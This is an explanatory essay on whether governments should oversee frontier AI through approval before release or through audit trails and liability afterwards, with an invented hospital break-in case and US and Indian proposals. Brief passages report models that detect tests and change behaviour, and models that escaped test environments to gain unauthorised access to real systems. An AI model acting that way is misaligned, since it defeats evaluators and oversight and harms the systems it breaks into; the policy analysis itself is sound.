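# Approval before release or audit trails after it: two ways to oversee frontier AI

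## What approval before release and an audit trail each do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Such models write software, draft documents and, increasingly, operate computers by themselves. Governments have two main ways to limit the harm these models can do. One is approval before release, which allows a developer to release a model only after an outside body has found that it meets a standard. The other leaves developers free to release but requires them to keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of events and decisions that others can later use to work out what happened and who was responsible. In both cases, release means making the model available outside the company that built it.

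### From training to users

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the first long stage, pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other content, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces the weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Post-training then adapts the model for particular work, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

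An AI product needs more than model weights. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Developers also write scaffolding, software that lets a model make plans and use tools such as a browser. A model with scaffolding is called an agent. These additions matter for oversight because weights that can only produce text in a chat window can change files on a server once somebody connects them to one.

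A new model's first users are usually the developer's own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using highly capable models for AI research with limited outside oversight. This internal use can begin almost as soon as training ends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones.

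Release takes several forms. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball distinguishes hosted inference, where users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, from open-weights release, where they download the parameters. A hosted model's weights stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can log requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Once the weights are open, the developer can do none of this with copies that others hold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists recalling a model from the market as an option for developers when the risk stays too high, but open weights remove that option.

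Developers also update the model after release, and other companies retrain it or build products on it. In Ball's draft, whoever substantially modifies the weights becomes the developer of the modified model. A business that only rents a hosted model controls the prompts, the context it supplies and the guardrails around each call, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, but it doesn't control the weights, the training data, the updates or what the provider logs.

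### Where each system begins and ends

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum of required experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on them. For medicines, the company runs the trials and may not market the drug until the US Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the results and approved it. For aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design and, separately, the manufacture of duplicates, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains. Copying an AI model takes no factory, so its approval would depend almost entirely on the judgement about the design.

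Lawmakers can require approval at different stages. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), as quoted by the AI Now Institute, described a licence for wide deployment and potentially for development too. Of the US bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well. A licence might cover the weights, the whole system around them, or every later update. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly if regulators apply it simplistically, partly because the product is hard to define.

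*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical facts (the model version, data, configuration and test results) to the people responsible for them. Tamper-evident means that a reader can detect later changes to the record, though the design may not prevent them. The purpose is traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back to the model version, operator, user and decisions that produced it. An audit trail does not require outside approval before release.

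Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need with an imaginary bank whose AI assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version was live that day, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the deployment and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. In many present deployments those facts sit in experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and nobody can easily put them in order. The trail they propose would hold them in one sequence, with sign-offs and waivers entered as events alongside the technical ones. (These sign-offs are the company's own, and differ from a regulator's approval.)

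Several other arrangements resemble one of these systems but lack its essential part. Voluntary testing, for example, gives the government no power to block a release. The US executive order on frontier AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. In practice, the difference between voluntary testing and required approval can be small. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group at the government's request, then more widely after getting the go-ahead. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, interprets this as formalised government approval. Londoño (2026), an opponent of licensing, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" in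 *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*. Still, the arrangement differs from mandatory licensing because a developer may lawfully refuse, even if refusing would be unwise.

Published safety policies differ from both approval before release and audit trails. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk practices and empowering government bodies to check the claims. Companies do not need anyone's agreement before release. A policy states what a company intends to do, while an audit trail records what it did, including when it departed from the policy.

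Ordinary civil and criminal liability can also apply without any duty to keep records. Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses, and in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball expects enforcement after the fact to remain the main way of policing illegal conduct that AI enables. But if no law required the developer to keep logs, a court may have very little evidence to work with. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Rep. Lieu and a Republican colleague, would provide such evidence through incident reports (notices to an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm) and preserved forensic records.

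### A break-in at a hospital

In this invented case, a developer finishes training a model in January that can operate a computer by reading the screen, typing and running commands. The developer's staff use it in their own research through February, and in March the developer releases it as a hosted service. In April a software company builds a maintenance assistant on the model for network administrators, and connects it to tools that scan networks and store passwords. In May the developer updates the model so that it is less likely to stop partway through long tasks. One night in June a stranger opens an account with the software company under a false name and uses the assistant to break into a hospital's network. By morning hospital staff cannot open patient records.

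In January and February only the developer knows what the model can do. Under an approval rule, the developer must run the required tests and hand over the results, so the approving body learns how well the model breaks into practice networks before any customer does. That body cannot stop the developer's staff from using the model unless the rule covers internal use. Under an audit trail rule, the developer records the training run, the tests and the names of those in charge. Outsiders probably don't read these records yet, and only the developer can hold the model back.

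The approving body has the most power in March, when it can refuse the release or approve it on condition that the service blocks intrusion attempts. If it refuses, the June attacker has to find another model. With an audit trail and no approval, the model is released regardless, but the trail records the version, its safeguards and the executive who signed off. If tests had shown that the model was good at intrusion and the executive waived the concern, the waiver would be on record too. Any preventive effect the trail has in March comes from the executive knowing that.

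During April and May, no one party has all the relevant facts. The software company knows which tools it has connected and who its customers are, but it knows only what the developer announces about the update. The developer knows exactly what it changed but may know little about what its customers have built. The approving body tested the March model, without the scanner or the added persistence. It can act on either change only if the licence requires a new review, and somebody must then decide which changes are large enough to need one. Lawmakers face the same problem with disclosure. The version of the FRONTIER Act that the Office of Rep. Trahan summarised in July 2026 would require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model. An audit trail handles modifications more easily, since each is another entry, but the entries are in two companies' logs. Ojewale and colleagues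 suggest shared identifiers and signed references, which an auditor could use to confirm that two records belong together without seeing either firm's confidential material.

On the night of the attack, requests pass through the developer's servers, the software company holds the account details, and the hospital's equipment records the unusual connections. Either company could cut the attacker off within minutes if it noticed. An approval rule by itself doesn't require anyone to watch for an attack, although an approving body could have made monitoring a condition in March. A trail rule guarantees that the records exist, but not that any person or program will read them before morning.

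After the attack, the approving body can suspend the licence and toughen the tests, but its file of test results contains nothing about who attacked the hospital. With a working audit trail, investigators can trace the attack from the hospital's connection records to the software company's account, then to the model version that served it, the May update and the March signature. Prosecutors may then have a suspect to look for, and the hospital knows whom it might sue. They still have to argue about cause because, as Ojewale and colleagues concede, a trail shows the order of events without showing that one caused another. A record that the update came before the attack does not prove that the old version would have failed.

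If the developer had published the weights in March, the attacker could have run the model on private hardware in June. The developer would have had no account to suspend and no request log, and its audit trail would have ended at the download. The March decision would have been the last chance to keep the model from the attacker.

### What has to hold for each to work

An audit trail must meet five conditions to make someone answer for the break-in. Later sections test these conditions, and the one condition for approval, against evidence from AI and from older fields such as tax and accounting.

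1. It is complete. The April tools and the May update both appear in it, and so does the attacker's session. An event that nobody recorded leaves no visible hole.
2. Its entries were true when someone made them. If the executive wrote in March that the model had passed a test it never took, perfect storage preserves a falsehood.
3. Nobody has altered it since, or at least a reader can tell if someone has. The temptation is greatest in the days after the attack.
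4. Someone reads it in time. To stop the attack, that means the same night. To punish it, some months may do, provided the companies have not yet deleted the logs.
5. Consequences follow for the people whom the record identifies, and those people expected as much when they made their choices.

Ojewale and colleagues have their own requirements for an audit trail. It should cover the model's whole life, follow time order, be immutable, be accessible to auditors, and record decisions as events. These requirements overlap with the first and third conditions and make the fourth possible, but a specification for a record cannot ensure that its entries are true or that a regulator acts. Ojewale and colleagues note that integrity checks show the timeline to be complete only "relative to the stored log". They also warn that a busy system can generate millions of records, so reading them requires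 software that summarises them and picks out anomalies. In their general account, accountability requires identifiable actors, a body that can question them, and the possibility that they will face consequences for what they did.

Because a trail needs all five conditions, modest weaknesses add up. If, for illustration, each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a firm that leaves out awkward events probably also misdescribes them. Such clustering would raise the joint figure somewhat for the same individual odds. A trail that fails one condition may still be worth having, since a log that nobody read in June can be used as evidence to convict someone in October.

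Approval before release depends on a single condition, that the tests predict how the model will behave after release. In the hospital case, an examiner testing the model in February, with limited time and no network scanner attached to it, must foresee what a determined stranger will get out of an updated version in June. The examiner may pass a model that turns out to be dangerous or hold back one that would have done no harm.

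One condition is not necessarily easier to meet than five. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that developers do not fully know a model's capabilities when they deploy it, and Carpenter and Ezell write of deep ambiguity about the harms themselves. Some models can also now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to the press release that AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A February test of such a model could accurately show how it behaves in tests and still mislead the examiner about how it will behave in June.

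## The case for approval before release

Supporters of approval before release accept that tests can mislead. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". Sexton still wants mandatory vetting for every frontier model, and no release for any model that fails. Sexton argues that a wrong decision to release may be impossible to correct, and that competition pushes developers towards making it.

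### Harm that nobody can undo

Sexton's examples of catastrophic harm are bioweapons and sophisticated cyberattacks. A court can fine a company whose model helped start an epidemic, but the fine cannot undo the deaths. Sexton admits that such catastrophes were still theoretical in August 2026, though the capabilities, especially for cyberattacks, were not. In June, Anthropic (2026) published an *Advanced AI Framework* for governments that concentrates on four dangers the company considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

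Approval might be worthwhile even if reviewers missed most of the dangerous models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 20 frontier models a year and that one release in 200 would do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is then $10 billion a year. If review costs $100 million per model in fees and delay, it costs $2 billion a year, and reviewers would break even by catching one dangerous model in five. But nobody knows the real odds. If they are one in 2,000, the expected damage falls to $1 billion a year, and even perfect review would cost more than it saved. These figures also exclude the losses from harmless models that reviewers wrongly hold back.

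The argument is strongest for open weights, because nobody can undo the release once the weights have been downloaded. Theft has much the same effect. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a competing country stealing a newly trained model from a data centre with weak security. Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, therefore wants licences to cover security as well as the model's behaviour.

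In his November essay, Amodei argues that without a law, restraint by careful developers is not enough, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A careful company also loses ground to rivals and can lose customers to them. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after the company refused it on safety grounds. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified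 networks.

Still, a leading company can delay a release alone for some weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over possible critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes, while Anthropic maintained that its own models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards. By September 1 OpenAI was promising to release Astra broadly soon. A dangerous model might need a year's delay, and it is much less clear that a company could wait that long while others released their models.

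A legal requirement would delay every developer it covered, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by waiting. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whom Amodei would deal with through export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres and better protection of model weights. AI companies tried the voluntary alternative when they signed an accord at the White House on September 29 to police themselves. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and "no real enforcement".

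### From application to decision

The United States has no mandatory approval procedure for AI models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe ones, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The published proposals are detailed enough to show how an approval procedure might treat the March release in the invented hospital case.

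The developer must first work out whether the rule covers it. Sexton would define frontier models by the volume of training and by capability. Anthropic's test would cover developers that build models taking more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would exclude the software company that later builds the maintenance assistant, as well as a small laboratory that found a cheap way to train an equally dangerous model. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, and suggests reviewing the criteria every year and perhaps later switching to a threshold based on capabilities.

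The developer then assembles its evidence, which in Anthropic's framework includes tests for each of the four dangers and a system card, a public document describing how the developer tested the model, what it can do and how it behaves. A broader risk report, due every six months, covers the dangers that remain despite safeguards. The developer may cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the public versions, but the evaluator sees everything. The developer faces penalties for false statements. Smith would also require tests at intervals during training to record how dangerous abilities developed.

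Anthropic would require the independent assessment to be done by an evaluator that has no financial interest in the developer, has access to its most capable models and has the right to ask questions. The evaluator would state in a published review whether it disagrees with the developer's account of the risk. Sexton also wants the evaluator to consult the intelligence agencies. A model's skill at designing a pathogen, for example, may look different to someone who knows what a particular group has been trying to buy.

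The proposals differ most over the decision to release. Under Sexton's, a model that fails stays off the market, though every decision should have a time limit and be reversible where possible. Anthropic's framework lets the developer release a model without waiting for approval. A government agency can act if the developer skipped a required document, if the evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use.

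OpenAI's June blueprint gives the government less power than either. Khan (2026), who analyzes the blueprint closely in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that evaluation would be compulsory but the evaluator couldn't block a release. If the evaluation overran its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Of these plans, only Sexton's requires approval before release in the strict sense.

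Legislators also have to decide how much danger justifies a refusal. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, Politico obtained a confidential draft of an Anthropic proposal to block models only if they threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. One hospital losing its records overnight would probably fall short of that threshold. To refuse the March release, the assessor would need evidence that the model could do the same to a great many hospitals, or that patients would die.

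The assessor can also approve a model with conditions. Sexton favours tiered release, in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a model first so they have time to repair the weaknesses it finds. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily did something similar with Astra, initially limiting its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Smith suggests requiring the developer to monitor users' inputs and the model's outputs.

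Finally, changes to the model may call for a new review. Anthropic would require a new system card when a developer deploys a model that is materially more capable in one of the four areas than any it deployed before, or releases a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. If reviews followed the same rule, the May update in the hospital case would be hard to classify, because extra persistence seems harmless in ordinary tasks but can help with a break-in. The tools the software company added in April wouldn't trigger a review, because the developer had changed nothing.

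### CAISI or private verifiers

Sexton names two possible assessors and doesn't choose between them. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily. The other is a new kind of private company, the independent verification organisation, which the government would license to check developers' safety claims and procedures.

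CAISI would find it easier to use classified information, and everyone would know who had made the decision. But making the decision itself would also expose CAISI to pressure from the White House. Private verifiers might work faster and be less political, but the developers would pay them, and a verifier that rejects a client's model may lose the next contract. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that a common fund pay them.

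The political advantage of private verifiers is smaller than it looks. As Sexton describes the FRONTIER Act, a verifier reports an imminent danger, but the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to stop the model. Khan adds that the verification industry would have to start from nothing, and that a government assessor could be faster and more independent with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover. A government assessor seems the better starting point for so few developers, since licensing private verifiers would also require officials able to judge their work. CAISI would still have to acquire testing methods, skilled staff and model access, most of which the developers now have.

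Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically, and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year. Anthropic's spending threshold covers developers that spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. CAISI would have to examine several such developers with a budget equal to 1.5% of that threshold, or 10% if Congress granted $100 million.

Opponents of approval doubt that any agency could keep up. Sexton concedes that bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, whereas developers release frontier models every few months. Khan cites a precedent from cybersecurity: Congress passed a law on reporting critical incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. Supporters call for more money, and Smith also wants the agency to have the power to react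 quickly. More money would reduce delays, but it can't immediately supply methods that don't exist. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

If an underfunded assessor doesn't finish an evaluation in time, the developer can release the model anyway under OpenAI's deadline. A strict approval rule would delay the release, perhaps for months, and the pressure to approve models without proper evaluation would grow with the backlog. A legislature that wanted real approval would have to fund the assessor before the rule took effect.

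### Training, internal use or release

Approval at release does not cover the weeks before release when a developer's own staff use a model, and some of the worst incidents so far have come from unreleased models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). One of these incidents was an attack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face.

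Some models never come up for release. Anthropic's staff heavily use one called Model 2 for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

That practice may spread to the most capable models. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which draws on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping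 a model internal doesn't make it safe". Another idea under discussion is to keep the strongest models in-house and sell products for fields such as science and mathematics. A company that did so might never have to seek approval for its best model, even while using it to design the next one.

Proposals to license earlier stages, such as the 2023 one from Anderljung and colleagues, predate this problem. Smith's article, published in January 2024, divides the process into hardware, training and deployment, and describes a separate licence for each. Microsoft would need one for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith also considers a single deployment licence that depends on how safely the developer trained the model. That would give developers a reason to train models safely, but only if they meant to deploy them, and the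 licence decision would come too late if somebody had already stolen the weights.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by a government agency or authorised private bodies, with the power to block or reverse a model's deployment. In November, Amodei proposed extending that power to training and internal use. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Evaluators inside each company, with roughly an employee's access, would check that it followed its stated safety practices. Amodei also wants legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

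The November essay's other main proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty, and recommends a longer wait. The waiting period would also give an assessor time to test the model before it was used to develop its successor.

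A training licence has to rely on the developer's security, plans and record with earlier models, because the new model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Approval for internal use is easier to justify because the model can be tested by then, but reviewing every exploratory version would overwhelm a small agency. Anthropic's June framework offers a possible filter. It requires the company's risk reports to cover internal models only when they are substantially riskier than those it offers to outsiders, and an approval rule could use the same threshold. Without some rule of this kind, the assessor would examine only the models that companies thought safe enough to sell, missing the ones that worried their own staff.

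### Capture and political misuse

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the established companies. VandeHei and Allen quote the reasoning that compliance is a fixed cost, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but which would overwhelm the many small custom models that businesses now use.

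VandeHei and Allen respond that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of safeguards. This is a fair point about risk, but it makes the cost problem worse because it is a reason to bring small models under the rule. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most small models, which would meet much of Sacks's complaint but leave that risk unaddressed, so supporters can't fully rely on both replies.

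The thresholds also leave a problem for growing companies. Khan compares the requirements in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" at the point where a startup enters the frontier tier, and argues that the effect on competition depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Sexton says that the rules shouldn't deter responsible competitors but doesn't explain how to avoid this. One way would be to fund assessments publicly, so that a new entrant would pay to prepare its evidence but wouldn't pay the assessor's fee.

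Large developers could also capture the system by keeping it weak. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its evaluation methods with the companies it evaluates. A high bar for blocking, like the one in Anthropic's leaked draft, would leave most releases unaffected. The most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Khan's remedy is ordinary administrative procedure, in which the agency would consult the public and publish its reasons whenever it changes a binding rule.

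A government could also use the power to block releases against companies it dislikes. Sexton replies that it already can, citing the June 2026 order that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Sexton adds that a statute would at least replace improvised decisions with a predictable process. Under restraints that Anthropic's framework lists as possibilities, the agency could be required to hold equally capable models to the same standard, act only on listed violations rather than its own view of the risk, and face fast court review. It might also have to sue before it could impose anything.

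These restraints would make it harder to single out one company, but someone must still decide what counts as an unacceptable risk. Limiting the agency to the evaluator's findings mostly moves that decision to the evaluator. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science, but still supports the power to block releases, preferring it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

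Requiring a lawsuit would also cause delay. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests provisional orders that lapse unless a court upholds them within a set period. Such an order could work even after release if the model is hosted, but for an open-weight model it would have to come before the first download.

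## The case for records and accountability after release

In the invented hospital case, no examiner could have tested the model in February with the network scanner that the software company added in April. Critics of approval think this problem is general, because what a model does depends on its task, tools and setting, and nobody can list all the combinations in advance. They would therefore rely on records and liability once the model is in use.

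Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers can connect a model to any three of 50 tools and set it any of 1,000 kinds of task. That makes 19,600 sets of tools and 19.6 million combinations of tools and task. An examiner running 10,000 tests a day would need more than five years to test them all, and a 51st tool would add about 1.2 million combinations.

But the examiner doesn't have to try every possible use. Most would be ordinary office work, and an examiner worried about network break-ins can test for the underlying skill. A model that can't get through a practice network with good tools is unlikely to manage it with poor ones, though someone may later build better tools. The argument is therefore much stronger against an approval body that tries to rule out every kind of harm than against one that checks for a few catastrophic abilities.

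Much of the thinking on records and accountability after release comes from India. In March 2024, the government there told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

### Firebreaks and liability

Two months before that advisory, Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani argued in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that assessing AI in advance was the wrong approach. Sanyal sits on the Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister, which issued the working paper but does not endorse its contents.

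A complex adaptive system, such as an ant colony, a city or a stock market, has many parts that respond to one another and change as they do so. A small change in one part can have a large effect elsewhere, and studying the parts separately doesn't reveal what the whole will do. Sanyal and colleagues give an AI example, a facial recognition system whose settings come from a second program that searches for good designs. If the search program develops in an unexpected direction, the recognition system may change dramatically even though nobody decided to change it.

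Sanyal and colleagues conclude that regulators can't reliably sort AI systems by risk in advance, as the European Union's AI Act tries to do. A system that is low-risk today may be high-risk tomorrow because people use it differently or its abilities have grown. They don't trust companies to regulate themselves either, and they reject Chinese-style bureaucratic control as closed and lacking feedback.

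Their alternative includes an audit trail. Developers would publish standard factsheets covering data sources, training procedures, revision logs and known limitations, and would face regular compulsory audits. The law would set out in advance how developers, operators and users share liability. Compulsory incident reports and a "traceability chain" would supply the facts, and a specialist regulator would keep one national registry of algorithms and another of unexpected events. The aim is to give developers "skin in the game", so that the prospect of liability makes them careful before anything goes wrong.

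The rest of the plan doesn't depend on records. Partitions would separate all AI systems, however safe they seemed, so that a failure in one couldn't spread to others. People could halt a system by manual override. High-risk actions would have to pass an authorisation point, where several qualified people must agree. If the maintenance assistant in the hospital case had needed the consent of two known administrators before accessing a network, the June attack might have failed even if nobody had read a log.

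These controls also require somebody to decide in advance what is dangerous. Sanyal and colleagues do so when they propose keeping AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons. In their passage on traceability, they also describe "categorizing sectors and apps by risk level", which is close to what they criticise the EU for. Their case supports repeating assessments, and limiting the damage when one is wrong, better than it supports not assessing at all.

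Sanyal and colleagues take financial markets as their model. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far, companies publish audited accounts, and directors can be personally liable for what their companies do. They consider this regulation effective "across decades of turmoil", which seems too generous because those decades include the crash of 2008. They also list licensing among the tools that weed out misconduct in finance, so their model combines approval with records. They concede that markets have no parallel to an AI system that repeatedly improves itself.

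### The AI Chain

*DEPA AI Chain*, by volunteers at the Indian think tank iSPIRT, describes a design closer to a pure audit trail. The AI Chain would extend the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing personal data by permission, to the making and use of AI models.

The volunteers call their approach "techno-legal", meaning that software should enforce a legal requirement or at least produce evidence of whether people met it. iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, published in September 2025, argues that legislators normally begin by listing the ways a thing can fail, but that nobody can write such a list for AI. The volunteers would instead start with a basic system and extend it as failures come to light. They add that India, with 1.4 billion people, has too few judges and auditors to police AI by hand.

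Whenever a model did something, the AI Chain would issue a receipt. The receipt would identify the user by a code and give the model and dataset versions, the kind of operation (such as generating or moderating content), the time, and the operator or process responsible. The issuer would sign it digitally and add it to the end of a log, which would hold only this metadata, not the user's request or the model's answer. A hash chain, in which each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, would expose later changes. A related structure, a Merkle tree, would let an auditor confirm that an event was in the log without reading all of it. Similar records would cover earlier stages, from the consent and licences for training data to the model's release.

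The volunteers point out that web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. Browsers use certificates to check that a website is genuine, and Chrome and Apple require the bodies that issue new certificates to enter them in public logs. This is a good precedent for the technology, but the incentives differ. Issuers have a strong reason to log certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, whereas someone running a downloaded model on private hardware can skip the log without losing anything.

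In the AI Chain, a self-regulatory organisation would carry out light routine audits. After an incident, auditors, courts and regulators could use the receipts to reconstruct what happened. A follow-up, iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0*, accepts that the technology by itself may not be suited to assigning liability or enforcing penalties.

iSPIRT is frank about other limits too. The AI Chain would record who made or changed a piece of content, and when and how, but could not confirm that the content was true. Judgements about bias and safety would fall to later audits and outside assessors. People and companies outside the chain could ignore its rules, and courts would still have to reach verdicts. The volunteers do go too far when they call the evidence "indisputable", because a signed receipt can still be false.

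In the hospital case, the receipts would help investigators trace the attack, but they would not contain the commands that broke into the network, and the user's code would lead to a false name. iSPIRT would allow the release of further details under legal process, but no one would have kept the conversation. To prove what the assistant did, one of the companies would have to store the conversations for a while, which is the kind of record-keeping the design is meant to avoid.

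### Matthan's objections

Rahul Matthan, a well-informed critic of these plans, heads the technology practice at the law firm Trilegal and advises India's finance ministry on digital public infrastructure, according to his Carnegie Endowment profile. He has written a book in favour of building regulation into technology. He doesn't want a law specifically for AI.

Matthan replied to Sanyal and colleagues in February 2024 in *CAS Regulations for AI*, a column for the newspaper Mint. He agreed that India needed an expert regulator able to change rules quickly, but thought it was too late for partitions. Developers have built AI from shared components, so isolating a power grid's systems is still possible but would mean building them from scratch and giving up much of what already exists. He also doubted that human overseers could keep up with machines, and preferred a more accurate reading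 of a medical scan to one that somebody could explain.

Matthan's objection to "distinct accountability" matters most for an audit trail. Services such as Zapier let people with no programming skill combine several companies' products. He argues that when such a combination causes harm, it may be impossible to assign responsibility to one person or company. That is a good reply to anyone who expects a trail to identify a single culprit, but courts often divide blame among several parties, and a record of what each one did would help them. In the hospital case, the developer, the software company and the attacker might each bear some of the blame.

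Matthan then criticized a government subcommittee's report of January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, the subcommittee suggested using consent artefacts, the digital records of permission in India's data-sharing system, to give everyone involved in AI a permanent identity. The authorities could then track their actions and assign liability. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, found it unclear whether the subcommittee wanted to regulate how companies design AI systems or only to give regulators better tools. Sridhar also warned that relying on voluntary commitments would weaken the whole plan.

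India designed the consent system to protect privacy, but the subcommittee wanted to use it to track people. Matthan wrote in *The Report on AI Regulation*, also for Mint, that the idea "makes my skin crawl". He also thought it wouldn't work, because consent managers, the intermediaries that handle permissions, cannot establish unique identities or see the data that passes through them.

iSPIRT's September answer addresses Matthan by name. It proposes giving each service a different code for the same person, so that two services can't compare notes. India already does something similar with Aadhaar, its national identity system, by letting people present a replaceable number in place of the real one. On surveillance, the volunteers reply that secure tracking does no harm in itself. The danger comes when people in power, or others with access, misuse the data, and they trust cryptography to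 detect and prevent unauthorised access.

This answers the objection that consent managers can't see the data, because the receipts would come from whoever operates the AI system. The answer on privacy is only half convincing. Separate codes stop companies from combining their records, but somebody has to combine them to trace an attack through two companies. Whoever does this, whether a court, a regulator or the body that issues the codes, could also track people for other reasons, and cryptography offers little protection against an official with authorised access. Metadata can also be revealing, for example if it shows that someone used a mental health service every night for a month.

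iSPIRT doesn't explain who would check identities in the first place. Aadhaar has a government behind it, but the AI Chain would also have to identify foreign developers, automated agents and people with false papers. So the answer shows that a less intrusive chain than the one Matthan attacked is technically possible, but leaves open who would run it and who would watch them.

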